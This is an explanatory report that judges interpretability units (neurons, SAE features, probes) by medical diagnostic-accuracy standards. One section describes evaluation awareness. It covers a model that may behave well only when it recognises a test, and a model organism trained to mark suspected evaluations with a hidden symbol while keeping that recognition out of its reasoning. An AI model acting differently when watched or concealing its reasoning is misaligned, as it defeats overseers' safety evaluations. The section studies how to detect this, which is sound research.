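# Judging concept-detecting units in neural networks by the standards of diagnostic test accuracy

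## What it means to say that a unit detects a concept

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a long list of unlabeled numbers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what those numbers stand for. Researchers in this field often report that some part of a network detects a particular concept, such as butterflies, buses, a famous bridge or mistakes in computer code.

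Doctors rely on claims of much the same form. A laboratory measures the level of a substance in a patient's blood, compares it with a cut-off and reports a disease as present or absent. Medical statisticians have a standard method for finding out how often such reports are right, called the diagnostic accuracy study. Very little of this method is specific to medicine. It needs a number for each case, a cut-off and an independent way of establishing the truth. A researcher who says that part of a network detects butterflies should have all three.

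### Neurons, features and probes

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that gives one number per input, called the unit's activation. The definition is deliberately loose because the parts that researchers study have different origins.

A neuron is the simplest kind of unit. It multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight fixed in training, adds up the products and passes on the result. AlexNet, an early and much-studied image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, has 4,096 neurons in its fc6 layer. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined neuron 1199 of that layer in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. Among 721,536 photographs, 59 of the 60 that activated it most strongly showed monarch butterflies. Zhou and colleagues had proposed in 2015 that a unit should count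 as an "object detector" when more than 75% of its top 60 images contain the same object. By that rule the neuron is a monarch butterfly detector, though Gale and colleagues reject the label.

Image networks also contain channels. A channel applies one small filter at every position in the image, so its output is a map with a number for each position. Researchers can reduce the map to a single number per image, such as the maximum, and then treat the channel like a neuron.

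Single neurons often resist any tidy label. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons: each concept gets its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to unpack them. It works in two steps. Given the layer's activations x, the encoder computes a value for each of a very large number of "features",

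fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ belong to feature i. The decoder then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per feature, with the values fᵢ as the weights. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt x and also penalises the total size of the feature values. The second penalty pushes most features to exactly zero on any given input, which leaves a short list of active ones.

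Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. The largest had 33,554,432 features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). One of them, feature number 31,164,353, is well known as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occur on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. It also activates on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Anthropic told the public that the model contains a combination of neurons that activates on a mention or a picture of the bridge.

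To build a probe, a researcher first picks the concept, such as whether a passage is in French, and collects labeled passages. For each passage the network produces a list of activations x, and the researcher fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w · x + b is high for French passages and low for others. This score is the probe's activation. Oikarinen and colleagues count such weighted combinations of neurons as units. The usual claim about a probe is that it predicts the labels of passages not used in the fitting.

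Nobody chooses in advance which concept a neuron or an SAE feature will detect. Researchers have to describe the unit after finding it, and they may revise the description as evidence comes in. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a republished version of the paper by Templeton and colleagues, describes a feature that was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. The feature was also active on the same misspelling in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on the misspelling in a set of English walking directions, so it wasn't a general detector of typing errors. But it was active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, neither of which involves a misspelling, and the researchers settled on "a broad variety of errors in code". Each description would have required a different test. If the feature is active on a program that divides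 by zero, that is a false alarm if it is described as a detector of typing errors in code, but a correct hit if it is described as a detector of code errors.

### The parts of a diagnostic accuracy study

*STARD 2015*, a guideline for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in medicine (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), calls the test under evaluation the index test and the disease it should detect the target condition. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether the disease is present. The guideline reserves the term "gold standard" for a reference standard that makes no errors, and few of those exist. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* points out that the patient's true state usually stays uncertain, so a study can only measure how well the index test and the reference standard agree.

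Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a diagnostic accuracy study as a comparison of an index test with a reference test on a specific population. Investigators choose a group of patients, give each patient both tests, and sort the patients into four categories by the two results.

*Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* (Whiting, Sterne and colleagues, 2008) includes real data on the tumour marker CA-19-9 as a test for pancreatic cancer, from 90 patients with the cancer and 51 without it. At the chosen cut-off, 68 of the 90 tested positive and 46 of the 51 tested negative, so the test missed 22 cancers and raised 5 false alarms. These results also depend on the cut-off. A lower one would catch more of the missed cancers and might raise more false alarms.

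A study of a unit has the same parts, with inputs in place of patients:

| Diagnostic study | Study of a unit | In the case of neuron fc6.1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Input | One photograph |
| Study population | Probe set, the collection of inputs on which researchers test the unit | 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly |
| Target condition | Concept | The photograph shows a monarch butterfly |
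| Measured level | Activation | A number from 0 to 95 |
| Cut-off | Threshold | Under the top-60 rule, the activation of the 60th strongest image |
| Index test | The unit together with its threshold | The neuron, read at that threshold |
| Reference standard | Whatever procedure decides that the concept is present | ImageNet's own category labels |
| Prevalence | Base rate | 1,241 monarchs, about 0.17% of the images |

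The index test in the table is a unit together with a threshold. A unit alone provides only an activation level, like a blood marker with no chosen cut-off, so it can't classify an input as positive or negative. The phrase "the butterfly neuron" doesn't specify a threshold, and two researchers who use it may have different tests in mind. Despite the name, probe sets have no special connection with probes, and researchers also use them on neurons and SAE features.

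### The two-by-two table and the measures it yields

Suppose a researcher runs a unit on 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show a monarch butterfly.

| Activation | Butterfly present | Butterfly absent |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Above 20, up to 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Above 0, up to 20 | 15 | 135 |
| 0 | 5 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The researcher sets the threshold at 20. The upper two rows become positive results, the lower two become negative results, and four counts remain:

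| | Butterfly present | Butterfly absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above threshold | 80 true positives (TP) | 45 false positives (FP) | 125 |
| At or below threshold | 20 false negatives (FN) | 855 true negatives (TN) | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

This is the two-by-two table, and nearly all the standard measures are ratios of its entries. *%diag_test* (Muthusi, Young and colleagues, 2025), a paper on statistical software for both medical testing and machine learning, gives the formulas in the same form.

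| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall, hit rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 855/900 = 0.95 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) = 1 − specificity | 45/900 = 0.05 |
| Positive predictive value, PPV (precision) | TP / (TP + FP) | 80/125 = 0.64 |
| Negative predictive value, NPV | TN / (TN + FN) | 855/875 = 0.98 |
| Positive likelihood ratio | sensitivity / (1 − specificity) | 0.80/0.05 = 16 |
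| Negative likelihood ratio | (1 − sensitivity) / specificity | 0.20/0.95 = 0.21 |
| Youden's J (informedness) | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.75 |

Sensitivity and specificity go down the columns and give the chance of a correct result when we already know whether the photograph contains a butterfly. The predictive values go along the rows, from the result back to the truth, which is how anyone using a test has to reason. The two kinds of measure can differ greatly for the same unit. Here only 5% of the photographs without a butterfly exceed the threshold, but 36% of the photographs that exceed it have no butterfly, because there are nine times as many photographs without butterflies as with them.

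The likelihood ratio connects the two directions. It works on odds, the number of cases with the concept divided by the number without it, and the rule is one multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

Before anyone looks at the activation, the odds of a butterfly are 100 to 900, or 1/9. A positive result multiplies the odds by 16 to give 16/9, a probability of 16/25, or 0.64, which is the PPV from the table. A negative result multiplies the odds by 0.21, which lowers the probability to about 2%, or one minus the NPV. Likelihood ratios do not depend on the prior probability of the condition, as *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) notes, but the PPV does. In the CA-19-9 data, 68 of 73 positive results were correct, a PPV of 93%. If the investigators set the mix of patients themselves, that figure does not describe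 any real clinic. Pavlou and colleagues point out this limitation for all studies that recruit the sick and the healthy separately.

Youden's J combines sensitivity and specificity into one number. It is 1 for a test that makes no errors and 0 for a test that comes out positive equally often with and without the condition. Gale and colleagues use it under the name "informedness".

The last of the common measures needs the full set of activations and no threshold at all. For every possible threshold one can plot the sensitivity against the false-positive rate, and the resulting line is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In the invented data a threshold of 50 gives a sensitivity of 0.40 and a false-positive rate of 0.006. A threshold of 20 gives 0.80 and 0.05. Counting any activation above zero gives 0.95 and 0.20. The area under the curve, or AUROC, has a direct meaning. Take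 one photograph with a butterfly and one without, both at random. The AUROC is the chance that the butterfly photograph has the higher activation, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(activation with concept > activation without) + ½ P(the two are equal).

The invented data contain 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If two photographs in the same band count as a tie, and each tie counts as half, the butterfly photograph ranks higher in 84,512.5 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. A unit whose activation carries no information about the concept would have an AUROC of 0.5.

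All of these numbers can change with the choice of photographs or texts used to test the unit. Similarly, for medical tests, Bossuyt and colleagues call it well established that even sensitivity and specificity vary from one setting to another, depending on the kind of patients tested and the tests they have already had.

### One measure under several names

According to research that Whiting and colleagues review, doctors tend to confuse sensitivity and specificity with predictive values, even though medicine has agreed on what these terms mean. Interpretability has no such agreement, so two papers can use "recall" for different ratios from the same table.

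In the medical convention, the unit is the test and the concept is the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues reverse these roles. They evaluate the text description that researchers attach to a unit, and they consider a description good if a person can use it to predict when the unit will be active. The prediction therefore comes from the description, and they check it against the unit's activation. They call this framing "simulation" and the medical one "classification". True positives and true negatives are the same in both, but false positives and false negatives are swapped. For example, suppose a unit described as "monarch butterfly" is inactive on a photograph of a monarch. This is a false negative in classification, because the unit failed to detect the butterfly, but a false positive in simulation, because the description implied that the unit would be active.

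| Medical convention | Invented unit | Name in Oikarinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.64 | Recall |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | Precision |
| (PPV + NPV) / 2 | 0.81 | Balanced accuracy |
| (Sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.875 | Inverse balanced accuracy |
| AUROC | 0.94 | Inverse AUC |

Both framings are valid, and Oikarinen and colleagues call the choice arbitrary. They warn that related papers, including Zhou and colleagues', use the other one. But swapping the framings can reverse a conclusion. A reader with a medical background who learned that a unit had high "recall" in Oikarinen and colleagues' sense would assume that it rarely misses the concept. The figure only means that the concept is usually present when the unit is active, and the unit might still miss nearly every case. Their comparison of 18 such measures is hard to follow without this translation.

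*Scaling Monosemanticity* aims to show the "specificity" of its features, meaning that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. In diagnostic testing, this is called positive predictive value (PPV). Medical specificity is the share of inputs without the concept on which the feature stays inactive. A feature can have high medical specificity even if most of its activations are false alarms, because inputs without the concept are so numerous.

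The word "sensitive" also has an everyday meaning. Anthropic described the bridge feature to the general public as "sensitive to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge", meaning that mentions of the bridge activate it. This is separate from how many mentions activate it, which the researchers found difficult to measure.

Gale and colleagues define the false-alarm rate in their methods exactly as medicine defines the false-positive rate. They then report that, at the threshold with the best Youden's J, more than 99% of the images above threshold for neuron fc6.1199 were false alarms. That figure is the share of positive results that were wrong, or one minus the PPV, rather than the false-positive rate. The neuron's J at that threshold was 0.82, and sensitivity can't exceed 1, so specificity was at least 0.82 and the false-positive rate was at most 0.18. Both figures are correct, but the 99% makes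 the neuron look like a much worse detector.

From here on, this report states all results in the medical convention, with the unit as the test and the concept as the truth, even where the original papers used different terms.

### Correlation, detection and representation

"This unit detects butterflies" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

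In the weakest sense, a unit detects a concept if its activation correlates with the concept, so that it tends to be higher when, for example, a butterfly is present. A higher average activation on images containing the concept is enough to support this claim, as is an AUROC clearly above 0.5. Gale and colleagues give figures for a channel in VGG-16, another image network, that earlier work had labelled a bus detector. Its average activation was 131.9 on images of buses and 16.1 on other images, a ratio of about eight. Yet it was active on 99.0% of the bus images and 63.9% of the rest. Treating any activation above zero as a sign of a bus therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 0.990/0.639, or about 1.5, which means a positive result raises the odds of a bus by only about half. A higher threshold does better, but only 45 of the 100 images that activated the channel most strongly showed buses.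 The correlation is large, but it doesn't establish how well the channel distinguishes buses from other things.

A much stronger reading is that the network uses the unit to represent the concept, so that changing the unit's activation changes what the network does with butterflies. Establishing this requires intervening on the unit; counting hits and misses is not enough. For example, a probe may pick out French passages almost without error while the network makes no use of the direction that the probe reads.

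The detection claim, which is the main subject from here on, lies between these, and a diagnostic accuracy study can settle it. The claim is that, for a specified set of inputs, activations above a specified threshold go with a particular concept at a stated sensitivity and false-positive rate. How good these numbers must be for a unit to count as a "detector" is partly a question of terminology, as Gale and colleagues concede. They suggest that, on the most demanding view, only a unit with perfect sensitivity and specificity would qualify. A more relaxed standard would require some threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, so that sensitivity and PPV both exceed one half. The invented butterfly unit meets both conditions at a threshold of 20, with 80 hits, 20 misses and 45 false alarms. It fails the first condition at a threshold of 50, where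 it misses 60 of the 100 butterflies, and the second at zero, where it has 95 hits and 180 false alarms.

A dispute over the Golden Gate Bridge feature depends on where the threshold is set. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post that is otherwise positive about the research, objects to naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly. It says that most of the time this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had found that the strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge, and they were not very concerned about the weak ones, because large activations affect the model's behaviour most. The two sides hardly disagree about the facts. The post describes a test with a threshold of zero, while the researchers defend one with a much higher threshold, which they did not specify.

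## Who decides whether the concept is present

The reference standard determines which inputs contain the concept, and any mistakes in it affect every figure in the two-by-two table. Choosing a standard may seem easy for monarch butterflies. It is harder for errors in code, where two programmers can disagree about whether a line is a bug, and harder still for concepts that leave no visible trace in the input.

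### Five sources of labels

Oikarinen and colleagues tabulate where earlier evaluations of units got their labels. The usual sources are crowdsourced raters, existing labelled datasets (some labelled pixel by pixel), another model, and inputs generated to show the concept. For a few concepts, a written rule can also decide the label.

People are the natural judges of anything they can see or read, but they overlook things and disagree. ImageNet files each photograph under a single category. A photograph of a monarch butterfly on a flower may be filed under "daisy", and if neuron fc6.1199 is active, the table records a false positive even though a monarch is present. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites disagreement between expert labellers of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in remote sensing. Majority votes hide some of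 this disagreement, because a narrow vote and a unanimous one produce the same label.

Pixel annotations mark which part of an image belongs to each object. Researchers can then score a channel by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that are both active and inside the object, divided by the number that are active, inside the object, or both. But a channel that is active only on the wheels of buses may detect every bus and still score badly, because wheels are a small part of a bus. Annotators also work from a fixed list of categories, so a channel that detects something not on the list can only be matched to the closest category.

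A written rule gives the same answer every time and can label millions of tokens, provided that the concept has a definition in terms of characters. Anthropic's interpretability team chose such concepts in 2023, when it studied SAE features in a language model with a single layer. One feature seemed to detect Arabic script. For each token the team took the string s of characters leading up to it and estimated

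log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ],

which measures how much likelier the string is in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. This was easy to estimate because Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, keeps Arabic characters in blocks of their own. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3,300 at a threshold of zero. The PPV was only 25% where the feature was barely active and reached 98% at activations above 5. For sensitivity the team gave no hit rate. It reported a correlation of 0.74 between the feature and the rule over 40 million tokens, and noted some misses, such as the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different feature was active instead.

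Rules fail when the characters in a text don't reliably indicate the concept. The same team's rule for DNA sequences allowed only the letters A, T, C and G, so it labeled real DNA such as "TGG AGT" as negative because of the space. When the researchers looked at examples on which the DNA feature and the rule disagreed, the feature was right in all but two. That is reassuring about the feature, but a recheck limited to disagreements can only raise its score, because it misses any mistakes that the feature and the rule share.

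Most interesting concepts can't be defined by the characters in a text, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to judge whether they are present. The model works from a description of the concept, which is often vague. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined descriptions that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller language model. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". One reads "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Some concepts are also hard for language models to judge. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to produce labels and found that most of its mistakes concerned spelling, because a language model receives text as tokens and has no direct access to the letters inside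 them. They used a simple program for those cases instead.

In the last method, the label comes before the text. A researcher prompts a generator to write sentences that mention a day of the week, and the request serves as the label. This produces as many positives as the researcher needs, even for rare concepts. But some sentences may not match the request, and the generator tends to produce obvious examples. A unit that detects nearly all of them may do worse on the indirect references in ordinary text.

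### Checking only the positives

A high level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood can indicate prostate cancer. A biopsy can establish whether a man has the cancer, but doctors recommend one only if his PSA is above a cut-off such as 4 ng/ml. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out that researchers therefore have little information about cancer in men below the cut-off. This is called partial verification, and it is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

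Suppose a researcher studying the invented butterfly unit checks only the 125 photographs above threshold and finds butterflies in 80. The researcher can correctly calculate the PPV as 0.64, but cannot determine sensitivity. The 875 photographs below threshold might include 20 more with butterflies, for a sensitivity of 0.80, or 320 more, for a sensitivity of 0.20. Calculating sensitivity from the checked photographs alone would be worse. It would come out at 100%, because all 80 photographs known to have butterflies are above threshold. Specificity would come out at zero, because the 45 photographs known to have no butterfly are above threshold too. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same errors, with sensitivity too high and specificity too low, in medical studies that drop unverified patients.

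According to Oikarinen and colleagues, perhaps the most common way to evaluate a description of a unit is to show raters the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. This method measures only positive predictive value (PPV) at a high threshold.

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* used the company's own model, Claude 3 Opus, to score how well text matched a feature's description, following a rubric. It tested four features, chosen because they were easy to interpret, on roughly 1,000 examples each, including both weak and strong activations. The researchers checked some of the scores by hand. Strong activations matched the descriptions closely and weak ones less so. However, all the examples had activations above zero, so the exercise could not reveal misses, where the concept is present but the feature is inactive.

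The researchers acknowledged the gap and gave two reasons for it. It is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and a feature may stand for something narrower than its description, so it won't respond to much of the text that fits the description. The second reason is an odd excuse, since low sensitivity would reveal that the description is too broad. As a basic check, they ran the model on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features every time. This is good evidence that the feature isn't tied to English, but an encyclopedia's definition of the bridge is a very easy positive case.

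Huang and colleagues had already built a test that could detect both misses and false alarms. They started from an OpenAI project that had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons. Each description's score was the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the description alone. Only about 1,700 neurons scored 0.8 or more. Huang and colleagues drew 300 of these at random, so the descriptions they tested were among the best by GPT-4's scoring.

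To look for misses, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence containing each one. To look for false alarms, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the activating words fit the description. They then checked the material by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones. They counted any activation above zero as positive.

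The average sensitivity was 0.64 and the average PPV 0.50, which the paper calls precision and recall respectively. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56, against zero for descriptions paired with neurons at random. The descriptions were clearly better than chance, but a typical neuron still missed about a third of the sentences that should have activated it. One neuron, described as detecting days of the week, was active on a sentence about a music class on Wednesday, but it missed one about shopping on Thursday and was active on one about Philadelphia. The PPV needs more caution than the sensitivity, because the researchers set the mix of sentences.

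GPT-4's own scores had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so they were no guide to which descriptions were better. This may be partly because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, a range so narrow that any correlation would be weak. But the scoring method also has a flaw, which Huang and colleagues illustrate with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score rested on ten passages, the five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", as predicted, so the mistake shows only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the description will nearly always get a perfect score despite being wrong about half of what it covers.

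### When the test influences its own reference standard

Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of X-rays and CT scans as tests for a faulty shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the scans. Using the index test as part of the reference standard in this way causes incorporation bias, which makes the estimates of both sensitivity and specificity too high.

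A unit's activations can influence the labels used to test it. Researchers collect inputs that activate the unit, write a description to cover them, and then use that description to decide which inputs contain the concept. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they broadened a feature's description from misspelt variables to errors in code, which turned the feature's activations on division by zero from false alarms into hits. Revising a hypothesis is fine, but the inputs that prompted the revision can't also count as evidence for the revised version. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore want researchers to test a description on data they didn't use to write it.

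Fresh data do not solve a related problem described in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026), which reviews 44 studies of AI programs that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of the studies, the reference standard was an expert's reading of the same image that the program had received. The paper distinguishes this from incorporation, since the program's output played no part in the readings. But if a lesion does not show up on the image, the expert and the program will both miss it, and the table will record a true negative. Such misses are common. When pathologists examined tissue from human jaws, they found that a single digital X-ray had revealed only 27% of the lesions. One family of commercial programs had a sensitivity of 92.3% against readers of the same X-rays and 47.9% against three-dimensional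 scans that specialists had read blind. These figures come from two studies that also differed in size, patients and design, so the reference standard may not account for the whole gap.

A test can seem much more accurate than it is if it makes the same errors as the reference it is compared with. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the test's true sensitivity is 80% and the reference detects only half of all infections. The test's apparent sensitivity is also 80% if the two make errors independently, but it rises to 96% if they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4.

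Language-model judges are open to the same objection, because the judge reads the same text as the model that contains the unit and may have learned from similar data. Claude 3 Opus, for example, scored features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model of the same generation from the same company. If both models misread a sarcastic remark in the same way, the mistake counts as agreement. How much this matters depends on the concept. A careful reader is an adequate reference for whether a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, because the text contains everything needed to decide. Deciding whether a statement is a lie also requires knowing what the speaker believed.

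Blinding addresses a simpler danger, that someone who knows the test result may look harder for confirmation. Pavlou and colleagues cite a comparison of ultrasound with venography, an X-ray examination of the veins, in which nothing indicated that the doctors reading the venograms were unaware of the ultrasound results. Medical studies often don't report whether they used blinding. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of studies of a blood test for infection in newborns, found information about blinding in only 2 of 18 reports.

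Interpretability researchers usually study a feature on a page of examples with the activating words highlighted. Anyone who reads a passage this way already knows the test result and where in the passage to look for the concept. In Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer model, one researcher scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. This guarded against favouring features over neurons, but the scorer could still see the activations. A labeller who was blinded, as in a medical study, would see inputs above and below the threshold in random order, with the activations hidden, and would decide whether each contained the concept before learning the test result. For most units this would require little more than shuffling the examples and hiding the highlights.

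### A perfect unit and an imperfect labeller

Even a blind and independent labeller makes mistakes, and when a concept is rare, a very low error rate can badly distort the results. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs contain the concept, and the unit is active on all of those 100 and no others. The labeller correctly marks all 100 but also marks 1% of the other 9,900 as containing the concept.

| | Labelled present | Labelled absent | Total |
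|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Unit inactive | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 199 | 9,801 | 10,000 |

The unit's apparent sensitivity is 100/199, or 0.50. A researcher who trusted the labels would conclude that the unit misses half of all cases, when in fact all 99 "misses" are the labeller's false alarms. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives the general formula. With base rate π, true sensitivity Se and specificity Sp for the unit, and Se_R and Sp_R for the reference standard,

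apparent sensitivity = [π·Se_R·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_R)(1 − Sp)] / [π·Se_R + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_R)].

For a perfect unit, the second term in the numerator is zero, so the unit's apparent sensitivity equals the labeller's PPV. A unit can appear more sensitive than that only if it shares some of the labeller's mistakes. This limit depends heavily on the base rate. If half of the inputs contained the concept, the same labeller would give the perfect unit an apparent sensitivity of 0.99. At a base rate of one in a thousand, it would be 0.09.

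If the labeller misses half of the real cases but never marks the concept as present when it is absent, a perfect unit still has an apparent sensitivity of 1. Its apparent PPV drops to 0.50, because half of its correct positives are counted as false positives.

Sherwin's formulas can also be reversed to recover the true figures from the apparent ones, as long as the labeller's error rates are known and its errors are independent of the unit's. In the example, 199 labelled positives and a labeller specificity of 0.99 give exactly 100 real cases. But a small error in the assumed specificity can change the result greatly. If the researcher took it to be 0.985, the formula would give about 50 real cases. Hand-checking 500 negatives would estimate a 1% error rate with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so for rare concepts the check on the labeller may need to be larger than the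 study of the unit. It often takes less work to have a second, more careful labeller review everything that the first one marked as present.

### Labels for a condition inside the model

Some of the concepts that matter most to safety researchers describe the model's own state instead of its input. One is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make safety evaluations worthless, so researchers want a probe that detects this recognition. To find out whether a probe works, they need to know which prompts the model recognised as tests.

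*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains why the available labels are inadequate for establishing whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A prompt's origin doesn't establish this, because a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and ordinary users sometimes set tests. Asking the model afterwards shows what it can work out when asked, which may differ from what it recognised at the time. Searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested can miss cases, because models don't always write down what they have recognised. When the UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, the newer one identified evaluations more often when asked (45.5%, up from 12.5%) but mentioned them spontaneously less often (2.3%, down from 11.0%).

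Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to supply the label itself. Researchers call a model with a deliberately implanted property a model organism, by analogy with laboratory animals. The team trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight language model, on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep using the symbol in its answers but not to mention the symbol or evaluation in its reasoning. The presence or absence of § in each answer then serves as a label for whether the model recognized an evaluation in that interaction.

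The symbol responds, as it should, to information about whether the conversation is an evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers by default and in 94.3% when the model was told in its instructions that the conversation was an evaluation. When the model was told that it was not, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark the team tried.

The team then tested ten linear probes. Four came from contrasting prompts that state outright whether the model is under evaluation. The other six came from the original model's written reasoning, which a language-model judge had sorted by whether it mentioned being tested. The judge was blind to the prompt, the dataset and the model's identity, and its labels matched a human reader's on 47 of 50 samples. All ten probes were built on the original Qwen model, so they could not have learned what the symbol meant. The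 team also read the activations before the symbol appeared. The table gives AUROCs just before the model starts to reason, for the best probe and one of the four built from contrasting prompts.

| Benchmark | Answers with § | Best probe (from reasoning) | Probe from contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 14.8% | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 0.850 | 0.931 |
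| EvalAwareBench (requests with added test cues) | 11.7% | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers (requests with hints of a test) | 4.8% | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The best probe's median of 0.661 is weak, and it is probably too high, because it comes from the best of ten probes at the best of several reading positions. The four probes from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, and all four scored below chance on WildChat. The score of 0.931 on BBH is high, but it is weak evidence that a probe detected the concept. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this one word predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so a probe could score well by picking up the wording.

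The symbol is an imperfect reference standard too. It tends to appear on prompts where the original model's output had described the question as looking like a test item (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not on prompts where the output had suggested that the user wanted to test the model (−0.09). On Triggers, the original model's output expressed suspicion about the user's intent in 27.0% of cases, while the trained model produced the symbol in only 4.8%. If the trained model still represents that suspicion internally without producing the symbol, a probe's correct detections will be counted as false positives. The chance-level scores on Triggers and EvalAwareBench could therefore come from poor probes, from a label that misses one form of awareness, or both.

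## How the threshold is chosen

Even with a reliable label for every input, a researcher has to decide how high an activation must be to count as "present" before filling in the two-by-two table. Interpretability papers use several rules for choosing this threshold and often give the choice only a sentence. The invented example of a butterfly unit and 1,000 photographs illustrates how much the results depend on that choice. The example gives counts only at thresholds of 0, 20 and 50, so some entries are ranges.

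| Rule | Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any activation above zero | 0 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Top 0.5% of photographs | Above 50 | At most 0.05 | At most 0.006 | Unknown |
| Top 60 photographs | Between 20 and 50 | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0.006 to 0.022 | 0.67 to 0.92 |
| Highest Youden's J | 20 or 0 (a tie) | 0.80 or 0.95 | 0.05 or 0.20 | 0.64 or 0.35 |
| False-positive rate of at most 5% | 20 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
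| False-positive rate of at most 1% | 50 | 0.40 | 0.006 | 0.89 |

The unit and the photographs are the same in every row.

### Any activation above zero

Zero seems a natural cut-off for an SAE feature because the feature is exactly zero on most inputs. Using it means accepting a threshold set in training, since a feature computed as max(0, w · x + b) is above zero only when w · x exceeds −b. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that this threshold determines both whether the feature is active and the point from which its strength is measured. If training raises the threshold to screen out noise, every genuine activation comes out too small. In the paper's toy example, the setting that measures genuine activations best leaves the feature active on half of the inputs where it should be off.

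Later designs separate deciding whether a feature is active from measuring how strongly it is active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives each feature its own positive threshold θ. Values below θ become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. Training sets θ to minimise the error in the rebuilt activations plus a fixed penalty λ for each active feature. At the best θ, keeping a borderline activation reduces the error by λ on average. This calculation does not refer to any concept. Choosing a different λ changes the thresholds, and so can change whether a feature counts as "active" on a given text.

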